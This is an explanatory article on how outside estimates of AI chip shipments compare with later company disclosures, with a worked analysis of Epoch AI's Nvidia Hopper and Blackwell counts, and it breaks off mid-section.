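# Checking AI chip shipment estimates against later company disclosures

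## What is estimated, and what companies later reveal

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are data-center processors built for training or running AI models. Nvidia is the largest seller, and its chips are called graphics processing units, or GPUs. Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and some smaller firms design others. Who can train and run large AI models depends largely on how many of these chips there are and who holds them, but the companies that know the count seldom publish it. Outsiders estimate it from revenue, prices, factory output and satellite images. Occasionally a company discloses a figure that can be used to check earlier estimates.

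### Why the counts stay private, and who wants them

Listed companies have to report revenue but generally not unit sales. Sellers have a reason to withhold unit sales, because a customer who knew both figures could calculate the average price other buyers pay. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported one quarter's revenue for Nvidia and for Vera Rubin, its newest chip generation, but these dollar figures don't show how many chips it sold. Nvidia's data-center segment also combines GPUs with CPUs and networking hardware, which, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, obscures GPU revenue. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI, finds that buyers rarely disclose their purchases from Nvidia either.

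Investors want chip counts because revenue can grow through higher prices as well as more chips, and because a few customers account for much of that revenue. Fortune (2024) called Nvidia's large unnamed buyers "mystery whales". Researchers want the counts to gauge how fast AI can advance. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You used estimated chip sales to calculate that the computing power sold per quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

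Governments' first concern is where the chips go. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of global AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Governments may eventually also want to verify a treaty that limits AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would follow each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors track nuclear material. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that such tracking is feasible because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates the advanced packaging that these chips need.

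Tracking new chips does not locate the ones already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes finding those through several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is optimistic about such a census, since a fairly small number of companies hold the great majority of the chips. Independent estimates would matter most where a government distrusted the records, but they are already used in planning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Epoch AI for a world total in the low millions of high-performance chips, and infers that making a monitoring sensor for each could take anywhere from many months to a couple of years. An error of a factor of two in the chip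 count would throw off that schedule.

### The estimators

Epoch AI discloses more about how it makes its estimates than the other organizations that produce them. It publishes its methods and much of its code, and where it can, it gives a 90% interval, a range it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI says most of these intervals extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It opened its sales database in January 2026 and reported a world total equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

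Omdia, a technology research firm, bases its estimates on companies' capital spending, server shipments and information from the supply chain. The public sees its figures mostly through the press. Fortune, for example, reported its estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in 2024. SemiAnalysis specializes in semiconductors and data centers and sells its detailed models to clients. One of them tracks data centers by satellite and is not open to the public, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. TechInsights, best known for taking chips apart to study their construction, also estimates shipments. Analysts at banks such as HSBC, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs forecast chip volumes and prices for investors, and journalists report some of their forecasts.

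Commercial firms often give outsiders a single number without a range or a model behind it. Epoch AI, for example, treats the outside estimates for the Chinese designer Cambricon as points without intervals. Readers can therefore check whether an interval was wide enough mainly for Epoch AI's figures. The estimators also draw on one another's work, so two published numbers that agree may share a source. Epoch AI takes chip prices partly from SemiAnalysis and HSBC, and it draws on Omdia and Bloomberg to divide chips among buyers.

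### Four routes to a number

The most direct calculation divides a seller's revenue by the price of a chip. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with quarterly "compute" revenue, which excludes networking, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models using remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports, then divides each part by an estimated average price. For 2024, the price range for the H100 and its successor, the H200, was $25,000 to $32,000, so $10 billion of sales could mean anywhere from about 312,000 to 400,000 chips. The split among models matters more than the price range, because the H20, a weaker version for the Chinese market, sold for less than half as much. Google buys its chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs, from the chip company Broadcom at a price that neither publishes, so the estimate starts with Broadcom's revenue and Google's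 likely share of it. The price is estimated from the cost of silicon, memory and packaging plus a guess at Broadcom's profit margin. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500, while at 50% it sells for $2,000.

Researchers estimate each buyer's chips by dividing a seller's total among its buyers. Nvidia gives a rough guide to the split, attributing about half of its data-center revenue to large cloud providers in the quarters that ended in January, April and July 2025. Epoch AI takes these providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and assumes that Nvidia includes Meta only when it refers to "hyperscalers", the largest data-center operators. Epoch AI bases individual shares on analysts' estimates, using figures from Bloomberg and Omdia to put Microsoft at about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. It then compares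 the implied spending with each company's capital expenditure. Keeping Meta's share at 11% would have meant that Nvidia received a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget in 2025, which seemed implausible, so the researchers raised the share to about 13%. An error in Nvidia's total affects the estimate for every buyer, whereas an error in one buyer's share assigns some chips to the wrong buyer.

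AI chip output can be estimated from manufacturing supply. An AI chip needs logic dies cut from a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. TSMC reports its wafer revenue by process generation, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. For example, $8 billion of 3-nanometer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, at $20,000 per wafer, implies 400,000 wafers. Converting wafers to AI chips requires knowing which customers bought them and how many good dies each wafer yielded. Morgan Stanley has forecast Amazon's chip output from its allocation of TSMC's packaging capacity. Epoch AI works in the opposite direction, using estimated chip sales to calculate the wafers, memory and packaging consumed, so its component figures are not a separate count of chips. Factory counts also include chips that have not yet been sold. Epoch AI's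 model assumes that a die leaves the wafer plant about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, but some chips wait far longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

The number of chips can also be estimated from the data centers that house them. Epoch AI finds cooling equipment in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and infers how much electrical power the computers inside can draw. It checks these estimates against permits for backup generators and companies' own statements. Dividing the power by the consumption of one chip, with an allowance for the rest of the server and other computing equipment, gives the number of chips. For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74, so a site with 100 megawatts of computing power and 1,000-watt chips would hold about 57,000 of them. Where Epoch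 AI had another reference value, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, although the researchers had tuned the model partly on those same data. When the type of chip is unknown, as it often is, they infer it from their own estimates of who owns which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. The method works best for single large sites. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so the sum of the known sites is closer to a minimum than a total.

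### What the number counts

An estimate and a company's figure can both be right and still differ, because "how many chips" has several meanings. Shipments are the chips a seller delivers during a stated period. The cumulative stock is all chips delivered up to a stated date, minus retired chips if the estimator accounts for them. Installed chips are the part of the stock already in place in a data center. H100-equivalents measure computing power by converting other chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed.

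Suppose a company receives 100,000 H100s between January and March and 50,000 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs between April and June. By June 30, it has not yet installed 30,000 of the TPUs. Shipments in the second quarter are 50,000 chips, the stock at the end of June is 150,000, and the installed total is 120,000. Epoch AI rates this TPU at about 2.3 H100s, so the stock is about 100,000 + 2.3 × 50,000 = 215,000 H100-equivalents.

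Epoch AI aims to count delivered chips, whether or not they are running. It does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. It converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing the peak rates of 8-bit operations in the makers' specifications, which real workloads may not reach. Growth measured in chips can differ considerably from growth measured in H100-equivalents. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Because cloud companies rent out much of what they buy, Epoch AI keeps one database of the chips' owners and another of the AI developers who use them.

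### What companies disclose, and how firmly

Disclosures vary in precision and in what it would cost the speaker to be wrong. From the most binding to the least, they are roughly these:

- Annual reports and other audited filings bind a company hardest. Auditors examine the accounts, and in the United States the chief executive and the finance chief certify the report. A unit count often sits in the commentary outside the audited accounts, but a false one still invites trouble with regulators and shareholders. Cambricon's report for 2025 gives 117,436 units sold. The figure is exact, but Epoch AI had to take out small chips for edge devices before using it, because it covers every product line.
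- Earnings statements come out each quarter, as a press release and a call with analysts. Securities law punishes material falsehoods here too, though auditors do not vouch for the commentary and the wording can be loose. In February 2026 Amazon gave a number of its Trainium2 chips "landed", which, as Epoch AI notes, could mean delivered or already operating.
- A keynote slide has to impress an audience, and the speaker chooses the unit. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed totals for the Hopper and Blackwell generations in late 2025, he counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because it contains two dies. Rules against misleading investors still apply on stage, and Epoch AI expects the head of a listed company to round sales down sooner than up.
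- An executive's target binds least. American law protects many forward-looking statements if the company attaches suitable warnings, and plans change. Meta announced in January 2024 how many Hopper GPUs it meant to buy that year, and Epoch AI found no later confirmation that it had done so. Intel set a goal of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips for 2025, then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of that year. Epoch AI doubts that Intel got there.

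A company's target can be used to check a forecast of what the company intends, but it doesn't show how many chips anyone received. A loosely worded statement about past deliveries is better evidence of that than a precise plan.

The record can show whether an estimator's intervals were wide enough and whether the errors shared a direction. If the 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the value that the company later discloses. Combining several estimates helps when they miss high about as often as they miss low, but it leaves the error in place when most miss on the same side. Both checks require prior tests, meaning comparisons in which the estimator fixed a number before the company disclosed its own. An estimator who already knows the company's figure can adjust a price or a market share until the model comes close to it. Such a reconciliation may well improve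 the next estimate, but it is weak evidence that the method would have found the answer unaided.

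## How to make an estimate and a disclosure comparable

Companies rarely disclose figures for exactly the same chips and delivery date as an estimate. Comparing the two therefore requires assumptions, and generous ones can make almost any estimate look right. Following the steps below in order, and settling each choice before calculating the error, leaves less room to pick assumptions that favor the estimate.

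### Step 1: Recover the vintage

A vintage is the version of an estimate as it stood on a given date. Estimators revise their numbers, and their websites usually show only the latest. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon gave the number as 1.4 million on February 5, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 1.4 million on March 23. The March vintage therefore agrees with Amazon's statement, although the January vintage was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

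The date on a document may not be the date an estimate was made. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which gives the 2.5 million figure, carries three dates. Its recommended citation is dated 2025, its passage on Trainium gives January 7, 2026 as the time of writing, and its download files are dated February 12, a week after Amazon's disclosure. A reader who relied on the file date would conclude that Epoch AI knew Amazon's number and ignored it. The January date is the right one, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* supports it by dating the database's release to January 8. Pages on one site can also differ in age. The overview page of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* still described the old Trainium method after the methodology page had dropped it.

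Data files and code are safer sources for an estimate than web pages. Nearly every row of Epoch AI's sales file gives a median with its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the notes can record when the model ran. Because Epoch AI updates the file daily, the test requires a copy saved before the disclosure. Without one, a reader may be able to rerun the old model from the published code's history.

An archived web page can display a single date even when its images and other parts come from different times. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) describes a weather forecast archived in December 2004 whose parts spanned 8.3 years. Similarly, *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) reports that old versions of wiki pages load the current version of each embedded image. An archived chart of chip sales that fetches its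 data when opened could therefore show this year's estimates under last year's date. The usual sign of this problem is a chart that disagrees with the text beside it.

Estimates made public only in newspapers are becoming harder to recover. The New York Times has blocked the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, since late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

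### Step 2: Decide whether it is a prior test or a reconciliation

The dates of the estimate and the disclosure often show whether the estimator already knew the company's figure, but one of the estimate's inputs can also be based on a disclosure.

In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI's researchers found that their count of Nvidia's Hopper chips was too low because their code had been using higher prices than they intended. Correcting the error alone would have pushed the count above the total that Nvidia's chief executive had announced a few months earlier, so they also raised their price assumptions slightly, and the count barely moved. Epoch AI explains in the notes to a price table that it adjusted the 2024 and 2025 prices upwards partly because of the chief executive's figure, so the resulting agreement with Nvidia is a reconciliation.

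A model can also be a reconciliation when the disclosed number is not one of its inputs. After Amazon's statement, Epoch AI again estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from the data centers that house them, without using Amazon's total. The result was 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million, which contains Amazon's 1.4 million. But the researchers already knew Amazon's number when they chose the ranges for the model's inputs, some of which they describe as rough guesses, so only the January figure can serve as a prior test.

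Even a prior test checks only what was still unknown when the estimate was made. Wallstreetcn's *Amazon CEO* (2025) reported in early December that Amazon had put over 1 million Trainium2 chips into production. An estimate made in January was therefore unlikely to fall below a million, and Amazon's February figure could test only how far above a million the estimate put the total. If nobody can establish whether the estimate or the disclosure came first, it is safer to treat the comparison as a reconciliation.

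### Step 3: Match product, geography, owner and date

The estimate and the disclosure need to cover the same products. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024 but didn't separate the models, so its figure can't be tested against a statement about Trainium2 alone. When the two figures use different units, the ratio between them is often close to a whole number. For example, Nvidia counts each Blackwell chip as two GPUs, which makes a correct estimate of chips look half as large as it should be.

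**Geography.** Nvidia left China out of its Hopper total, so the matching estimate has to leave out the versions made for that market, such as the H20. In Epoch AI's ownership data, "China" means companies based in mainland China, wherever they keep their chips, and smuggled chips are a separate category. A government statement about chips located in China would have to be compared with a different estimate.

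**Owner.** Amazon states that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than one million Trainium2 chips. Anthropic rents these chips, so the number can test an estimate of how many chips it uses but not how many it owns. Disclosures about groups of customers are also hard to compare, because the groups' membership changes. Large cloud providers brought in about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in mid-2025, and hyperscalers brought in slightly over half in the quarter that ended in January 2026. The second group includes Meta and the first does not. Epoch AI concluded that the big buyers' share had fallen, and lowered its estimate for each of them in that quarter.

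An estimate and a disclosure need to refer to the same date or period. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, and Epoch AI converts its quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each. When sales are rising, this places some chips slightly too early. Figures in a company's year-end report may also describe a date other than the end of the year. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips appeared outside the quarterly accounts, and Epoch AI takes it to describe February 5 instead of December 31. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that would add 12% in the five weeks between those dates.

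### Step 4: Match status

A buyer plans a purchase and orders the chips, the seller ships them, someone takes delivery, and an operator eventually switches them on. Epoch AI bases its count of delivered chips mostly on revenue, which chip makers record when they hand over the hardware. Epoch AI notes that the immediate customer may be a server assembler, so the chips may not have reached the data center yet.

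The length of the remaining stages is uncertain. In 2024 Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected Blackwell capacity to be running weeks to a month or so after the chips began shipping, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia's Hopper is hot*. The cloud company CoreWeave gave about three months for installation, and had shortened that to weeks by late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation, but notes that detailed evidence is lacking. Under that assumption, Google was operating between 55% and 87% of the AI computing power it owned at the end of 2025. A correct estimate of Google's deliveries would therefore look 15% to 82% too high when compared with a statement about operating capacity.

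Applying one lag to all chips is a simplification. Epoch AI imagines an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start operating at once. If the delivered stock triples every year, a uniform one-year lag would put a third of it in operation, but the true share would be 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3), or five-ninths. Lags also vary by product. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many systems with Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, by months.

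Treating a company's plan as an outcome can cause even larger errors. In January 2026, You et al. counted 1 million Trainium2 chips at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, based on the company's goal for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that the site had about 714,000 in late December. Counting Meta's 2024 purchase target as actual purchases would be the same kind of error. If an estimate and a disclosure differ only in timing, a later statement about the same chips should close most of the gap.

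### Step 5: Turn the company's words into a range

When a company says "more than" or "nearly", it gives only the minimum or maximum of a range, and the analyst has to judge the other end. For example, Amazon said "over 1.4 million" chips on its earnings call. Epoch AI reasons that Amazon would have said 1.5 million if it had reached that number, so it puts the figure between 1.4 and 1.5 million. It also suggests error bars of about 10% to account for uncertainty about status and date.

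A rounder disclosed figure is consistent with a wider range of true values. Amazon reported "over 1 million" chips in early December and 1.4 million two months later. Epoch AI's revised timeline has about 650,000 Trainium2 chips arriving in the second half of 2025, and at that rate two months of deliveries would explain little more than half of the increase. The rest probably arose because "over 1 million" meant well over 1 million, or because one figure counted chips in production and the other counted chips "landed". A range of 1.0 to 1.1 million for the December statement would have been too narrow.

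Rounding matters most for small numbers. OpenAI reported computing capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Rounding to the nearest tenth allows an error of 0.05 gigawatts either way, which is 25% of the first figure and under 3% of the second. Epoch AI also sees a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities, including cooling, rather than just the computing equipment. Each reading needs its own calculation, because a single wide range would hide which reading caused the disagreement.

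Some figures look more exact than they are. Bisnow's *Nvidia Earnings Show Strong But Shifting Data Center Demand* reported that, according to Nvidia's finance chief, the largest cloud companies were deploying "almost 72,000" Blackwell GPUs a week. Epoch AI records the same claim as almost 1,000 racks, and a common Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. If "almost 1,000" means at least 900, the range is about 65,000 to 72,000 GPUs a week. Calculating the total installed from this weekly rate also requires a start date and a record of how the rate changed.

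### Step 6: Compute the log error

The log error is the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the disclosed value:

log error = ln(estimate ÷ disclosed value)

The log error is positive if the estimate was too high and negative if it was too low. An estimate of twice the true value has a log error of +0.69 and one of half the true value has −0.69, so the two cancel in an average. As percentages, the errors would be +100% and −50%, and their average of +25% would look like a tendency to overestimate when there is none. Small log errors are close to percentages, so +0.10 means about 10% too high.

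When a company discloses a range, the estimate is clearly too high or too low only if the error has the same sign at both ends of that range. The estimator's interval contains the disclosure if the company's whole range lies inside it, and misses the disclosure if the whole range lies outside. If the range crosses a limit of the interval, the result is undecided.

If a company discloses only a minimum, such as "more than 1 million", the disclosure can show only that an estimate was too low. An estimate of 800,000 was too low, but an estimate of 1.3 million may have been right. Treating the minimum as an exact figure makes estimates look higher relative to actual shipments than they were, because actual shipments exceeded the minimum.

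### An invented example

In this invented example, an analyst estimates in January that a company had received 1.0 million AI chips by December 31, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 1.25 million. On February 4 the company announces "more than 900,000 deployed". The estimate came before the announcement, and both figures cover the same product, geography and owner. If we take the figures at face value, the log error is ln(1.0 ÷ 0.9), or +0.11, and the estimate seems slightly high.

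The wording suggests a range of 900,000 to 1 million, assuming a company with a million chips would have said so. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, it grew by 12% in the five weeks after December 31. Dividing the range by 1.12 gives a year-end total of 800,000 to 890,000, if "deployed" means only delivered.

Suppose instead that "deployed" means operating, and that chips start operating 13 weeks after delivery. The chips operating on February 4 would then all have been delivered by November 5. At the same growth rate, deliveries over the remaining eight weeks of the year would raise the total by a factor of 3.3^(8/52), or 1.20. The company's statement would imply that 1.08 to 1.20 million chips were delivered by December 31, so the analyst's estimate would be too low.

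| Lag from delivery to operation | Implied deliveries by December 31 | Log error of the estimate | 90% interval (0.8 to 1.25 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 to 0.89 million | +0.11 to +0.22 | Contains the range, barely |
| Half a quarter | 0.93 to 1.04 million | −0.03 to +0.07 | Contains the range |
| One quarter | 1.08 to 1.20 million | −0.18 to −0.08 | Contains the range |
| Two quarters | 1.46 to 1.62 million | −0.48 to −0.38 | Misses: estimate too low |

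The lag alone changes the verdict from too high to far too low. The verdict also depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI's factor of 3.3 measures computing power, and chip counts grow more slowly than that when each new chip is faster than the last. If the company's stock only doubled each year, a two-quarter lag would imply 1.19 to 1.32 million deliveries. That range crosses the upper limit of the interval, so the comparison would be inconclusive. Without the assumed ceiling of 1 million, the first row shows only that the company had received at least 0.80 million chips, which is no evidence that the analyst's estimate was too high.

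An analyst with a stake in the result could pick the half-quarter lag and report a near-perfect estimate. Choosing the lag before making the comparison prevents this, and reporting results for the whole plausible range of lags is better. Across the range Epoch AI uses, half a quarter to two quarters, this example doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low, or whether its interval was wide enough. A disclosure of the number of chips "received by December 31" would have settled both questions.

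### What companies choose to disclose

The procedure treats the company's figure as the standard, but the company chose the figure, how to word it and when to publish it. A company may round down out of legal caution, but one trying to attract customers or investors has a reason to round up, or to announce a milestone slightly early. In its model of OpenAI's computing power, Epoch AI assumes the true total is between 10% below and 20% above the stated figure, apart from rounding. Statements about another company's chips should have wider margins. OpenAI told its investors that its rival Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers the source potentially biased and uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

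Companies also choose when to disclose. Nvidia gave its weekly deployment figure amid talk of a slowdown in data-center demand, and the figure served to rebut that talk. Many organizations disclose nothing unless they have a reason to. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform and found little information about the chips used to train them.

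Companies tend to announce unit counts for products that are selling well, which skews the set of estimates that outsiders can test. Estimators are more likely to have underestimated sales of those products, while overestimates of failing products can go undetected. Intel has not reported Gaudi revenue separately since setting its Gaudi 3 target for 2025, as far as Epoch AI could find. An analyst who took that target at face value was probably far off, but Intel has published no unit count that could be used to measure the error.

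## Nvidia's totals for Hopper and Blackwell

Nvidia's most complete unit counts come from a slide Jensen Huang showed at a company conference in Washington on October 28, 2025, which compared sales of the Hopper generation with sales of its successor, Blackwell. Epoch AI's estimates come fairly close to both totals, but its researchers already knew Huang's numbers. Older estimates by Epoch AI, Omdia and TechInsights could in principle provide a fairer test, but each covers different chips or a different period from Huang's totals.

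### The October 2025 figures

According to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), Huang put Hopper's total at 4 million GPUs "in its entire life" and said Nvidia had already shipped 6 million Blackwells. He left China out of the comparison. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that the 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion, a figure Huang did not say aloud. The keynote recap on NVIDIA's live blog does not include the unit totals.

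Huang was speaking loosely. He first said the Hopper figure covered only the West and left out Asia as well as China, then said it excluded China. He also gave the period of Blackwell shipments as both four quarters and three and a half quarters.

Nvidia later corrected Huang's statement that it would sell half a trillion dollars' worth of Blackwell and early Rubin products over the next five quarters. (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.) Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* that, according to Nvidia, the sum covered all of 2025 and 2026 and included networking equipment, and about 30% had already shipped. That share probably refers to units, since the 6 million GPUs shipped are 30% of the 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs that Huang forecast. In dollars, 30% would be $150 billion, which is more than Nvidia's data-center business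 had earned since Blackwell sales took off.

Nvidia's financial quarter ended within days of the speech, and Epoch AI's count runs to the end of that quarter, so neither figure needs the kind of adjustment for growth that Amazon's February statement did.

### Why 6 million means 3 million chips

Huang counted the two dies in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs. He told the audience this, and Epoch AI found the same note in small print on the slide. His 6 million GPUs are therefore 3 million chips by the usual count of one per package.

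Nvidia's revenue supports this reading. Epoch AI considers $33,000 the lowest likely price for a Blackwell chip, so 6 million packages would have cost customers at least $198 billion. Nvidia's data-center revenue from February to October 2025 was $131.4 billion, including networking and the remaining Hopper sales, and Blackwell had brought in only $11 billion in the quarter before that. Three million packages at $33,000 each come to $99 billion, which is consistent with that revenue.

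Nvidia sometimes counts GPUs by package and sometimes by die. Earlier in the same speech, Huang said that the company's NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs, which is a count of packages. At the same event, Nvidia called its next rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, counting dies, since each Rubin GPU has two (Sun, 2025). By 2026, Nvidia was counting packages again and called the same rack the NVL72, with 72 GPUs. An analyst who applied the October convention to a 2026 announcement would halve a number that was already correct. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year* reported that 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped to four American cloud companies by March 2025. That figure cannot be a count of delivered packages, because the total outside China was only 3 million seven months later.

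Counting Blackwells in dies also narrows the rounding error. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, 6 million dies could be 5.5 to 6.5 million, or 2.75 to 3.25 million packages, and the Hopper total could be 3.5 to 4.5 million. If he rounded down, as Epoch AI expects, the ranges are 3.0 to 3.5 million Blackwell packages and 4 to 5 million Hoppers.

### Epoch AI's model, step by step

**Revenue.** The model starts from Nvidia's compute revenue.

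| Period | Data-center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

The compute column adds up to $263.5 billion. Its first entry is an estimate. Nvidia did not publish a networking figure for that year, so Epoch AI assumed that compute made up 75% of the total. Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion out of $100 billion in 2024, and the deduction for them is 1% to 5%.

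Nvidia's earnings commentary roughly shows how sales split between chip generations. The A100, Hopper's predecessor, dominated until late 2022. The H100 and H200 then made up about 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024, and most of the rest came from the versions for China. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data-center revenue. The next quarter, it made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Hopper sales rose again in the quarter that ended in July 2025.

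The B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, has to be estimated separately from the B200 because it costs more. Nvidia reported "tens of billions" of dollars in B300 sales by July 2025, which Epoch AI interprets as perhaps half of Blackwell sales. The B300's share reached two-thirds in the following quarter.

Epoch AI uses the geometric mean of each price range as its middle. For a range of $25,000 to $32,000, that is √(25,000 × 32,000), or about $28,300.

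| Chip | Year | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2022 and 2023 | $27,000 to $35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000 to $32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 |
| H20 (for China) | 2024 | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| B200 | all | $33,000 to $42,000 |
| B300 | all | $38,000 to $49,000 |

The Blackwell ranges took the most guesswork, because customers mostly buy Blackwell chips in complete racks. SemiAnalysis estimated the price of a B200 rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while HSBC analysts estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue, and other companies supply some of the parts. Epoch AI adjusted for both and estimated $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, then widened the range by what it calls a "somewhat unprincipled" amount. For the B300 it added 10% to 20%, mainly for the extra memory.

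Sales of complete servers also complicate the Hopper prices. According to one cost breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server sells for about 38% more than the GPUs inside it. But most customers bought their servers from firms such as Dell and Supermicro, and a 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own servers at about a fifth of its data-center revenue. By those figures, non-GPU parts made up less than 10% of revenue, and Epoch AI widened its price ranges to account for them.

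### How close the results come

The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, with the Blackwells split into about 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists updates to the sales database as recent as November 24, 2026, so the database's current numbers may differ.

| | Epoch AI | Nvidia | Difference | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
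| Hopper | 4.30 million | 4.0 million | +7.5% | +0.07 |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3.0 million | −15% | −0.17 |
| All chips | 6.84 million | 7.0 million | −2% | −0.02 |
| H100-equivalents | 10.65 million | 11.5 million | −7% | −0.08 |

The estimated total number of chips is only 2% too low, partly by luck, because the model's overcount of 300,000 Hoppers offsets much of its undercount of 460,000 Blackwells. The errors cancel much less in computing power, since a Blackwell is worth roughly 2.5 H100s. The surplus Hoppers add 0.3 million H100-equivalents and the missing Blackwells remove 1.15 million. The error is therefore closer to 7% when the estimate is used to judge how much AI the world's chips can train or run.

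Nvidia's Hopper total is rounded, so the true number could be anywhere from 3.5 million to 4.5 million, and the estimate of 4.3 million could be too high or slightly too low. The Blackwell estimate of 2.54 million packages is too low at both ends of the rounding range, with a log error between −0.08 and −0.25. Epoch AI points out that 2.54 million packages are about 5 million dies, which Huang would not have called 6 million.

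### Where the missing Blackwells might be

Epoch AI first suggests that the model assigns Hopper some revenue that belongs to Blackwell, which would explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count is low. The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $9 billion at the model's average price. Moving that sum to Blackwell, at an average of roughly $39,000 per chip, adds about 220,000 chips and brings the Blackwell total to 2.76 million. This closes just under half of the gap, and the new total is just enough to round to 6 million dies.

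Prices could account for the rest. Multiplying the model's Blackwell counts by the midpoints of its price ranges gives about $100 billion of revenue. If that revenue paid for 3 million chips, the average price would be around $33,000, at the very bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200 and well below its range for the B300. Epoch AI applies the price of rack systems to every Blackwell, but Nvidia also sells B200 and B300 chips outside such systems for a little less, and a weaker B100 for even less, which would lower the average. The model may also assign too much revenue to the B300.

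Epoch AI also estimated the price with a second method, which it gave less weight. It calculated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which at Nvidia's usual profit margins implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000. At $32,000, $100 billion would buy 3.1 million chips. This is weak evidence that the cost method was right and the rack prices were too high, because it relies on choosing between methods after seeing the answer and ignores the higher cost of the B300.

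Huang's loose wording could instead make the gap larger. Three and a half quarters before the speech was around the end of 2024, when Nvidia had already sold some Blackwells. If his 6 million left those out, the true total was above 3 million and Epoch AI's estimate was more than 15% too low.

### $126 billion or $100 billion

The estimated Hopper count looks good, but the revenue behind it does not match Nvidia's. Multiplying each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share gives about $126 billion, while Epoch AI reports that Huang gave a figure of $100 billion. His revenue figure and his count of 4 million Hoppers imply an average price of $25,000. At that price, $126 billion would correspond to 5 million Hoppers, and Huang is unlikely to have said 4 million if Nvidia had sold that many. At $30,000, it would correspond to 4.2 million, which fits his unit count but not his revenue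 figure.

Epoch AI offers several explanations:

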